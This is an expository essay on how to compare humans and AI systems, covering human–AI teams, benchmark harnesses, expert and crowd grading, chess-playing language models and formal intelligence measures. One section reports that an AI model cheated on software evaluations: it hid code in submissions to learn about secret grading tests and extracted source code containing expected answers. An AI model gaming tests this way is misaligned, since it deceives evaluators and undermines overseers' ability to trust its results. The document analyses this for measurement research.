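In the hotel task, people improved a great deal with the program's advice, but they would have done better still by accepting every answer it gave. In the bird task, accepting every answer would have lowered people's accuracy from 81 to 73 per cent. They reached 90 per cent with its advice, presumably because they could often tell when the program was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement.

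If people's mistakes were independent of the program's, at least one of the two would have judged 88 per cent of the hotel reviews and 95 per cent of the birds correctly. The bird team came close to this limit, while the hotel team fell far short. A person can reject correct advice in one case and accept bad advice in the next, so an average score cannot show which error was more common.

Newer AI systems have not removed this problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. The agents started partly from papers in earlier reviews of clinical medicine, education and software engineering. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few of the experiments had measured the AI by itself.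 The researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed some of the agents' mistakes.

Individual results varied widely in both reviews, so these averages are a poor guide to what would happen in a particular hospital. A hospital that wants a doctor to make the final decision for legal or ethical reasons, even if the program is more accurate, should compare the doctor's results with and without the program. To find out whether the program is better than the doctor, it also has to test the program alone, because even a large improvement in the doctor's results with advice wouldn't show this.

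How partners divide the work may also matter. Only three experiments in the earlier review gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their teams did slightly better than the better partner alone (g = 0.22), but this could easily have been chance. In the 2026 review, teams that divided the work did better than other teams, but the studies also differed in many other ways. Comparative advantage describes this kind of arrangement, which can help even a partner who is faster at everything if handing over the work takes little time or effort.

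In the 2024 review, the effect of teaming up also depended on the type of task. It reduced performance on tasks that required choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27) but seemed to improve it on tasks that involved creating something (g = 0.19), though the second result was too uncertain to rule out no gain. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person can supply the idea for a picture or document while the AI fills in the routine parts. Choosing a chess move can't be divided this way, because someone still has to pick one move.

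### Learning from a stronger player

A weaker player who cannot improve a stronger one's decisions can still learn by playing against it. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied the gradual spread of early chess computers, which let people practise when human partners were scarce. Players who trained with the computers improved, but they did not learn to exploit human errors, because the computers did not make the same kinds of mistakes as people. A stronger training partner is therefore not always better preparation for playing people.

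Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside AlphaZero for chess concepts that human players might not know. They used positions illustrating these concepts to teach four leading grandmasters, all of whom became better at solving such positions. They conclude that some of AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond what people already know but can still be learned by them.

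The grandmasters' improvement is evidence that people can learn something from AlphaZero's choices, while the evidence that AlphaZero is the stronger player comes from its games. A grandmaster who learns to find AlphaZero's moves in a set of chosen positions may not recognise when the same idea applies in a tournament, and four players are too few to show how many others could learn these ideas.

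## Comparing AI systems within a domain

The competitors in a test of AI models are less clearly defined than those in a chess match, because the same model can run with different instructions, tools and memory. The tester also has to decide how many attempts to allow and what counts as success. These choices can determine which of two models looks more capable.

### What it means for a model to try

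In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Their account resembles Jaster's account of human ability. They count a model as trying to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task, and they don't assume that the model has intentions.

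They suggest testing whether a model is performing a task by checking that its output changes when the task changes and stays the same when only the wording does. Suppose a user tells a model to answer "57" to every question, then asks for 23 plus 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it was not adding. If the user changes 23 to 24, a model that is adding will answer 58, while a model that is following the instruction will still answer 57. A model that is adding should also give the same answer for "23 plus 34" and "the sum of 23 and 34".

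To find out whether a model can do something, Harding and Sharadin would give it many examples of the task under several sets of conditions and discard the outputs that fail this test. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining examples under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. The procedure excludes lucky guesses and memorised answers. For example, experimenters found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect, so its high score on them was poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

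The account also explains why a model can refuse to do something it is able to do. Companies train their models on people's ratings of answers, partly to stop the models from producing hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly makes a model less likely to try, since a clever prompt or a little further training can bring the behaviour back.

They acknowledge that the test is hard to apply to translation, because almost any change to the wording changes the task. They also acknowledge that if training worked so well that no prompt could make a model try to produce hate speech, most people would say the model had lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. To deal with this case, they suggest counting only what a model could bring about by attempting something it has a real chance of attempting.

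### What a fair comparison requires

Harding and Sharadin argue that giving every model the same prompts, as testers often do, can hold one model back more than another. Suppose model X gets 80 per cent of questions right with one prompt and 60 per cent with a second, while model Y gets 70 and 75. Which model scores higher depends on which prompt the testers use for both. Harding and Sharadin would compare the models using the best prompt for each, which puts X ahead by 80 to 75. They exclude prompts that give away the answer, because they don't count repeating it as trying to do the task.

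Under this rule, testers have to find the best conditions for each model, and they may search harder for some models than for others. A company that tries fifty prompts with its own model and two with a competitor's will probably find a better one for its own. The search also needs a spending limit, because extra attempts can make up for a lower success rate. A model that solves a problem one time in five has a probability of about 0.89 (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. If someone can recognise the right answer, ten attempts by this model are more likely to produce it than a single attempt by a model that succeeds half the time. For a fair comparison, testers therefore have to state the tools, the number of attempts and the budget, and then look for each model's best prompt within those limits. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by distinguishing a general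 capability from a capability in a particular setting, where the tester holds fixed everything that users couldn't change.

They define a language model as its trained core, which takes a piece of text and scores each possible next word or part of a word. Everything else, including the prompt and the tools, belongs to the conditions. They call this choice largely a matter of convention, and suggest treating anything that stays the same in every test as part of the model. An agent also includes the harness. Either usage works, as long as nobody credits the model alone with a result that depended on its harness.

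### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how OpenAI's newest model did in September 2026 with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its models, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations. The table shows the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, with the total cost to the nearest hundred dollars.

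| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

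The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The better results also cost less, so a larger budget does not explain them.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, while Sol's score came from the standard one. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, so the difference in harness widened the gap but did not change which model scored higher.

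The ranking of Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is less certain. Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent and Sol's official score was 7.8, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official harness had held Sol back. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but Sol solved all six once it could keep its reasoning and condense old material. The technology site The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that Sol beat Opus 5 under these conditions. ARC Prize replied that it keeps comparisons fair by using a standard set-up without company-specific settings. The two also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had connected to Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface had.

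By Harding and Sharadin's standard, OpenAI was right to object to a harness that discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, because this could hurt one model more than another. But to show that Sol was more capable than Opus 5, somebody would also have had to look for the harness that suited Opus 5 best. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, which it says measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. A customer who will use those features should care more about the Provider Adapter result.

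The comparison with people depends on conditions too. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, drawn from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize tested without selecting for skill at puzzles. Astra was therefore more efficient than a typical successful player, but not necessarily the best one. In a third harness, Astra could write and run its own code, and for one maze game it wrote programs to find paths and predict guards' movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players did not have even a notepad.

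### When a model cheats

Even with the same harness, a score depends on what the tester counts as success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep working.

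Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column of the table applies the same three rules to an invented model that attempts 100 tasks of equal length, solving 40 honestly, failing 20 and cheating on 40.

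| Treatment of cheating | Sol's time horizon | 95% interval | Invented model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 40% |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 67% |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | 80% |

The hypothetical model scores below 50 per cent under the first rule and well above it under the others. If this happens with long tasks, changing the rule can steeply raise the estimated horizon even though the model's behaviour is unchanged.

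Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, which is what an employer who wants working software needs to know. But it may underestimate what the model could achieve without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can get a passing grade by any means, which is a real and worrying capability but different from skill at the intended tasks.

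Discarding the cheating attempts is closest to Harding and Sharadin's procedure, because a model that searches for the answer is not trying to do the task. But Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of examples. METR ran into this problem when it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of its estimate equalled more than five years of full-time work. The remaining tasks may also be unrepresentative. If the invented model cheated mostly when it was stuck, and could have solved only five of those 40 tasks honestly, its true success rate would be 45 per cent, not 67.

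The choice of rule changes how Sol compares with other models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the general trend in AI and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It also believes that the wording of a prompt can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have produced three different figures.

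### Experts who don't know whose work they are judging

Many kinds of professional work have no answer key, so testers ask people to judge the results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, compared AI models with professionals in 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task took an expert about seven hours and ended in a product such as a report, spreadsheet or slides.

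For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from the models and a professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6 per cent of the time. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives 38.8 per cent for GPT-5 and 12.4 per cent for the older GPT-4o.

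Whether Claude or GPT-5 did better depended on the kind of work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that GPT-5 won 22 per cent of comparisons on plain-text tasks and Claude won 14 per cent. Claude did much better on slides, spreadsheets and PDF files. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude stood out for layout and GPT-5 for accuracy. Neither was better at everything, so Claude's higher average partly reflects how many tasks required attractive documents.

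GPT-5's score also depended on its prompt. A prompt that told it to check its work thoroughly, for example by converting files to images and looking at them, raised its win rate by five percentage points. The share of its slide presentations with very bad formatting fell from 86 to 64 per cent, so GPT-5 was apparently already able to avoid some of these errors.

Two graders agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that each grader independently recognises the better piece of work with probability p, two graders agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.71 when p is about 0.82. Errors at this rate pull win rates towards 50 per cent, so a model whose work was better in 40 per cent of comparisons would appear to win about 44 per cent. This rough calculation assumes that one piece of work in each pair is objectively better, which may be false if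 the graders had different tastes.

The comparisons were not completely blind, because graders could guess where a piece of work came from. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. The tasks were also easier to begin than most real ones, because each prompt supplied all the necessary background, whereas professionals often have to find out what a client wants. The models did worse when the prompts left more out.

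Companies have released many stronger models since 2025, but OpenAI's launch results for Astra did not include GDPval. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version, in which models have web access and can run commands. Its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* turns blind comparisons between pieces of work into Elo-style ratings. In early June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rating, 1890. This rating ranks Claude against other models but does not measure how often a professional would prefer its work to a colleague's.

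### Ratings from public votes

On the website LMArena, anyone can ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. This is far cheaper than hiring experts, and it covers questions that people actually ask. But the questions visitors choose also determine how much each skill counts. If most of them ask for jokes and short explanations, the ratings will be a poor measure of skill in tax law. Visitors who ask about something they don't understand may also prefer a confident, well-organised answer that is wrong.

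Choosing which results to publish can inflate a rating. Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and random error typically moves a rating by 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will on average be about 15 points too high. If the company publishes only that rating, its model will seem better than an equally good model from a competitor that tested one version.

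Votes can also form cycles, as game results can. For example, three equal groups of voters might rank three models differently. Those who care most about accuracy rank them A, B, C; those who care about layout rank them B, C, A; and those who care about brevity rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A single list of ratings hides the fact that each group clearly favours a different model.

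### Is preferring an answer the same as deferring to its author?

Someone who compares two reports without knowing who wrote them relies on her own judgement of the work rather than deferring to either author.

If experts have long preferred a model's answers, people may have a reason to defer to it later. For example, if experts in tax law nearly always preferred one model's advice to that of experienced colleagues, a client would have reason to follow its next piece of advice without checking it. This depends on whether the experts could tell good advice from bad, and whether the client's problem resembles the ones in the test. It also depends on how bad the model's worst answers are, because a slightly clumsy report and a ruinous mistake each count as one loss in a win rate.

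Graders' preferences may also depend on qualities that matter little for deference. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on long office tasks and rated GPT-6 Astra about 90 points above GPT-5.6 Sol overall, which gives Astra an expected score of about 63 per cent against Sol. Astra's ratings were higher than Sol's for analysis but lower for presentation. Someone deciding whose conclusions to accept should look at the ratings for analysis.

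A model can be very useful to somebody who has no reason to defer to it. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the work herself if no draft is good enough. Suppose a task takes seven hours, reviewing a draft takes one, and half the drafts are satisfactory. With one draft per task, she spends an average of 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours. If she accepted every draft unread, she would spend almost no time, but half of them would be unsatisfactory.

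### Language models at chess

Chess needs no judges, and it can be used to compare language models, people and dedicated engines. Game Arena, a platform run by Kaggle and Google DeepMind, opened in 2025 with a knockout tournament between eight language models, which OpenAI's o3 won. One bad match can eliminate a strong player from a knockout, so Game Arena bases its ratings on matches between every pair of models. Google promised more than a hundred matches per pair in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, while the chess news site Chessdom later reported more than 40. The models received the positions as text and had no tools, and nothing checked whether their moves were legal. Google's later update, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, put Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top.

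These ratings compare the models with one another but not with people. *ChessArena* tested 13 language models in more than 800 games. None of them beat the version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100, and some lost to a player that chose its moves at random.

Newer models play much better. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had three leading models play 32 games each against eight engines of different strengths, and estimated their ratings on the scale of the website Lichess. They also tested their own small model, QUEEN, which connects a language model to the neural network of the chess engine Leela. The table shows the ratings, how often each model's first move avoided a serious mistake in 1,000 ordinary positions, and how well each model used chess concepts when explaining its moves.

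| Model | Rating | First moves without a serious mistake | Use of concepts, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 2.94 |

The median grandmaster has a rating of 2730 on the same scale, so Gemini's expected score in a hundred games against one is below five points. That figure is for blitz, and the grandmaster would probably play better with more time.

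QUEEN's lead over the other models is too large to be luck, but the order of Gemini and Sol is less certain. With 32 games against evenly matched opponents, chance typically moves a rating by about 60 points, so a gap of 130 points between two models could be partly or wholly due to chance. QUEEN's rating fell from 2539 to 2434 after one round of training and then rose again, which may also have been chance.

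QUEEN chose the best moves but used chess concepts less well than the others when explaining its moves. A pupil might therefore learn more from Gemini or Sol, even though both are much weaker players. However, Sol graded the explanations and gave itself the highest mark for concepts, so an independent judge might have ranked the systems differently.

As with cheating, the tester has to decide how to treat illegal moves. A model that makes one illegal move in a hundred will make at least one in about a third of its 40-move games. If an illegal move loses the game, the model will lose all of those games however well it plays otherwise, but if it may try again, the errors won't affect its results.

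Prompts also make a large difference here. *ChessBench* (2026) reports that 8 per cent of Claude Opus's moves were legal, rising to 73 per cent when the prompt listed the legal moves. The paper's byline is "Claude.ai", a chatbot, so its figures need independent confirmation. If they are right, the model's main difficulty in that test was keeping track of the board, and even with the list it would almost never have finished a game without an illegal move.

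A mistake that looks like ignorance of the rules can be hard to interpret. In chess, for example, noticing that a position is impossible is a different task from playing well. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) asked several models to evaluate a position with a white pawn on the first rank, which is impossible because white pawns start on the second rank and only move forward. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position. DeepSeek Chat called it winning for White, and GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also returned evaluations. So did Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, which gave White an advantage of about five pawns.

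Stockfish and other engines are much stronger than any of these language models. Chessdom reports that Stockfish has passed a rating of 3700, about 1,500 points above Gemini's, but the two ratings come from separate pools of players, so the true gap is unknown. There is still little doubt that the engines are stronger, since Gemini is far weaker than grandmasters, who are far weaker than the engines.

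An AI model can play chess by choosing each move itself or by writing a program that chooses the moves. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) tested the second approach by having chess engines written by AI coding agents all play the same opponents. The model and the program it writes are different agents, and the rating of one does not show how strong the other is.

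## From one domain to many

People often want to know which of two AI systems is more capable overall, not just which is better at chess or office work. If one agent dominates the other across all the domains, it is more capable overall. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how much each domain counts. The marks below, out of ten, are invented.

| Domain | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 | 6 |
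| Medicine | 5 | 8 |
| Translation | 7 | 6 |
| **Average, equal weights** | **7.0** | **6.7** |
| **Average, medicine counted twice** | **6.5** | **7.0** |

Neither program dominates the other. A leads if the three domains count equally, but B leads if medicine counts more than about 1.33 times as much as each of the others. Within chess, the goal of winning determines the weights, but few games or jobs combine chess, medicine and translation, so the weights across these domains need another basis.

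Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because the result depends on how people divide up the domains. If they split medicine into diagnosis and treatment, and each program keeps its medicine mark in both, B leads by 7.0 to 6.5. If they split chess into classical and blitz instead, A leads by 7.5 to 6.5.

We can judge whether one agent dominates another without weighting the domains, but dominance becomes rarer as the number of domains grows. Suppose A has a 90 per cent chance of being ahead of B in any given domain, independently of the other domains. A will be ahead in all of 20 domains about 12 per cent of the time, and in all of 50 about 0.5 per cent of the time. If agents that are good in one domain tend to be good in others, dominance will be more common than this.

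One way to choose weights is to start from a purpose. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post about the risk of humanity losing control to AI, proposes looking only at skills that matter for real-world strategy, such as persuasion, planning over years and predicting what people will do. An AI system that can't solve a Rubik's Cube by hand could pay somebody to do it, so that skill gets almost no weight for this purpose. Someone choosing a family doctor would need very different weights. The post compares AI agents with the best groups of humans, and a commenter objected that this standard will rise as people get help from AI.

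### A weight for every environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to find weights that do not depend on anyone's purpose. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player repeatedly guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time. If they are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

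Even in a single environment, it may be unclear which agent does better. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds as it explores, then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter handle this by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment determines how much early success counts.

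There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an intelligence test would mark that answer wrong. Their measure is

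Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate, and V(π, μ) is the total reward π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves its weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

This means that specialists can score poorly. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner, which keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten the learner takes the action that has brought the most reward so far, and otherwise it acts at random. Deep Blue plays chess superbly, but the rules of chess take many bits to describe, so chess counts for little in its score. It also gets little reward in simpler environments because it cannot adapt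 to them. The basic learner therefore scores higher. Legg and Hutter consider this the right result, since they want to measure general intelligence. They point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

Others have doubted whether simplicity is a good basis for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. A simple environment may be one that nobody will ever encounter. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that Google's self-driving system would be a much safer driver than AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, because AIXI starts without any knowledge of our world. How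 the two compare in other environments shouldn't matter to a passenger.

The measure is also impossible to calculate exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure K on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. Each bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 20 bits can change the weight by a factor of about a million, although Legg and Hutter took the fixed limit as a sign that the choice of machine hardly matters.

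Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of weights can affect the ranking. An environment could give the maximum reward forever to any agent whose first action is to go left, and nothing to any agent that goes right. Some choices of weights give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total. Any agent that happens to go left then scores above 0.999, and any agent that goes right scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

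Leike and Hutter prove that some choice of weights brings AIXI's score arbitrarily close to zero while other agents score almost 1. They also prove that any computable policy, including doing nothing, gets almost the highest possible score under some choice of weights. They conclude that scores on the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, are entirely subjective unless somebody can justify one reference machine over the others.

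The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller looked for machines that other machines can imitate with short programs, but the problem had no stable mathematical answer. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine doesn't help, because choosing the standard raises the same problem. The proofs don't rule out that some pairs of agents, such as the basic learner and an agent that acts at random, would rank in the same order on every reasonable machine. For more complex agents, Legg and Hutter admit that it is usually difficult to establish which scores higher.

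Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates another across all the environments a computer could simulate. For any two agents that sometimes act differently, one environment leads both to the first point where they differ, then rewards one agent's choice forever and the other's never. Another environment does the reverse. A grandmaster therefore does not dominate a squirrel across every such environment, because some of them reward exactly what the squirrel would do. Dominance is possible only over a limited list of domains, which somebody has to choose.

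### Equal weights and the no-free-lunch theorems

In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Humman cites "the no-free-lunch theorem" to try to prove that nobody is really better at chess than anyone else. There are several such theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known one in 1997, about procedures that search a finite set of options for the best one and never check the same option twice. It shows that all such procedures perform equally well when their performance is averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the options.

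A small example shows why. There are 16 four-digit strings of 0s and 1s. One agent sees the first three digits and predicts that the fourth will repeat the third. Another predicts that it will differ. Each agent is right about eight strings, and so is any other agent, because every three-digit beginning is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another.

The result depends on giving every string the same weight. If the last digit repeats the one before it in 90 per cent of the strings the world produces, the first agent is right 90 per cent of the time and the second only 10 per cent. Tessa illustrates this with a bet. If the charge of an electron has been the same every day of your life, you would be wise to stake ten dollars against ten million that it will be the same tomorrow. You would do worse in a logically possible world where winged monkeys eat anyone who makes that bet, but nobody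 has reason to give that world as much weight as the ordinary one.

The theorems don't support Humman's claim about chess either. The average they describe would have to include games in which the player who gets checkmated wins, but whether Assi is better at chess is a question about one set of rules. As Tessa tells Humman, if the theorems applied to chess as he suggests, he would be exactly as good at it as a five-year-old.

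Equal weights amount to assuming that the past gives no information about the future, so they are less neutral than they may look. Legg and Hutter make nearly the opposite assumption, that simple patterns are likely to continue. Real agents don't face exactly either mixture of problems, and they can differ greatly in how well they handle the problems they do face.

### Environments as voters

Weights are hard to justify, but it may be possible to compare agents without them. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) treats environments as voters in an election between two agents. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie.

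With a finite number of environments, Arrow's theorem implies that any voting rule meeting its other conditions must let a single environment decide every comparison. Alexander shows that this is unacceptable because, for any agent and any single environment without randomness, another agent can get the same reward by following a memorised list of actions and ignoring everything it observes.

With infinitely many environments, other rules become possible. Each corresponds to an ultrafilter, which lists the groups of environments whose votes are enough to win. The list has to meet four conditions:

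- The empty group does not win.
- A winning group still wins when more environments join it.
- If two groups win, the environments that belong to both also form a winning group.
- For any group, either it wins or the group of all the other environments does.

If there were only finitely many environments, these conditions would make one of them a dictator. Suppose instead that no environment could win alone. Then, by the last condition, the group of all environments except any given one would win. By the third condition, the environments common to all these groups would also win. But no environment belongs to all of them, so the empty group would win, which the conditions rule out. This argument fails with infinitely many environments because the third condition applies to only finitely many groups at a time, and any finite number of these groups have environments in common.

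Alexander calls A more intelligent than B if the environments in which A earns more reward form a winning group. This comparison always produces a result. It never produces a cycle, because if A beats B in one winning group and B beats C in another, then A beats C wherever the two groups overlap, and that overlap is also a winning group. Adding a third agent cannot change the order of the first two.

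This method has serious drawbacks. Mathematicians can prove that ultrafilters without a dictator exist, but no one can write one down, so nobody can use the method to compare two real programs. The choice of ultrafilter is also as arbitrary as the choice of weights. If A does better in every even-numbered environment and B in every odd-numbered one, one of the two groups must decide the comparison, and nothing about the agents determines which. A finite group of environments can never decide the comparison under an ultrafilter without a dictator, so A could beat B at chess, medicine and every other task people have ever set, and still rank below B if B did better in all the remaining environments on an infinite list.

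Voting ignores the size of each win. A lead of 10,000 units of reward in one environment counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by noting that for every environment there is another just like it with all the rewards multiplied by 10,000, so the size of a reward means little in itself.

Alexander wanted to prove general facts about intelligence rather than build a test, and one of these facts is about teams. Suppose two agents form a team that acts as both of them would for as long as they agree. When they first disagree, the team uses what it has observed to choose which one to follow from then on. By Alexander's comparison, the team is exactly as intelligent as one of its members. In ordinary experience, though, a clinic that sends heart patients to a heart specialist and skin patients to a skin specialist can be better than either doctor alone. In Alexander's system,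 either the heart cases or the skin cases belong to a winning group, and the other cases don't affect the comparison. He accepts that his comparisons treat intelligence as more uniform than it is.

### Does chess skill go with other abilities?

No one has found a formula for weights that everyone must accept. How much this matters depends on how often agents that are better in one domain are worse in another. Tessa tells Humman that people who are better than average at chess are usually better than average at other mental tasks too.

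*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between the two. The table shows the results for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that the better chess player in a random pair also has the higher reasoning score, assuming that both abilities follow a normal distribution.

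| Group | Correlation with fluid reasoning | Chance that the better player also reasons better |
|---|---|---|
| All players | 0.24 | 58% |
| Young players | 0.32 | 60% |
| Adults | 0.11 | 54% |
| Players without a chess ranking | 0.32 | 60% |
| Players with a chess ranking | 0.14 | 54% |

So Tessa is right about the direction, but knowing who is better at chess is only slightly better than a coin toss for guessing who reasons better in general. The correlation was stronger for numerical ability (0.35) than for verbal ability (0.19). It may be weaker among experienced players because they differ so much in how long they have practised. People who find chess hard are also more likely to give it up, which would leave less variation in reasoning among those who remain.

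These correlations do not show whether chess improves reasoning or good reasoners learn chess faster. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, combined 24 studies of chess lessons for children. Children who had lessons scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on later tests than those who did not. But none of the studies had an ideal design, which would assign children at random and compare chess with both ordinary schooling and another new activity. Any exciting new activity might have had the same effect.

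*Chess in Schools* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial in 100 English primary schools, some of which taught chess for a year in normal class time. A year after the lessons ended, pupils who had been taught chess and pupils who had not did equally well in mathematics. The trial tested beginners' lessons, so it cannot rule out some benefit from years of serious play. But there is little reason to expect someone who becomes much better at chess to also become better at medicine.

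### General factors and combined indices

Chess is a highly practised skill, but scores on ordinary mental tests are more closely related to one another. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a general factor explained this. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among tests.

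Agents can have quite different strengths even when there is a strong general factor. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the best single dimension accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55 per cent, of the variation in scores. A single overall score cannot represent the remaining 45 per cent.

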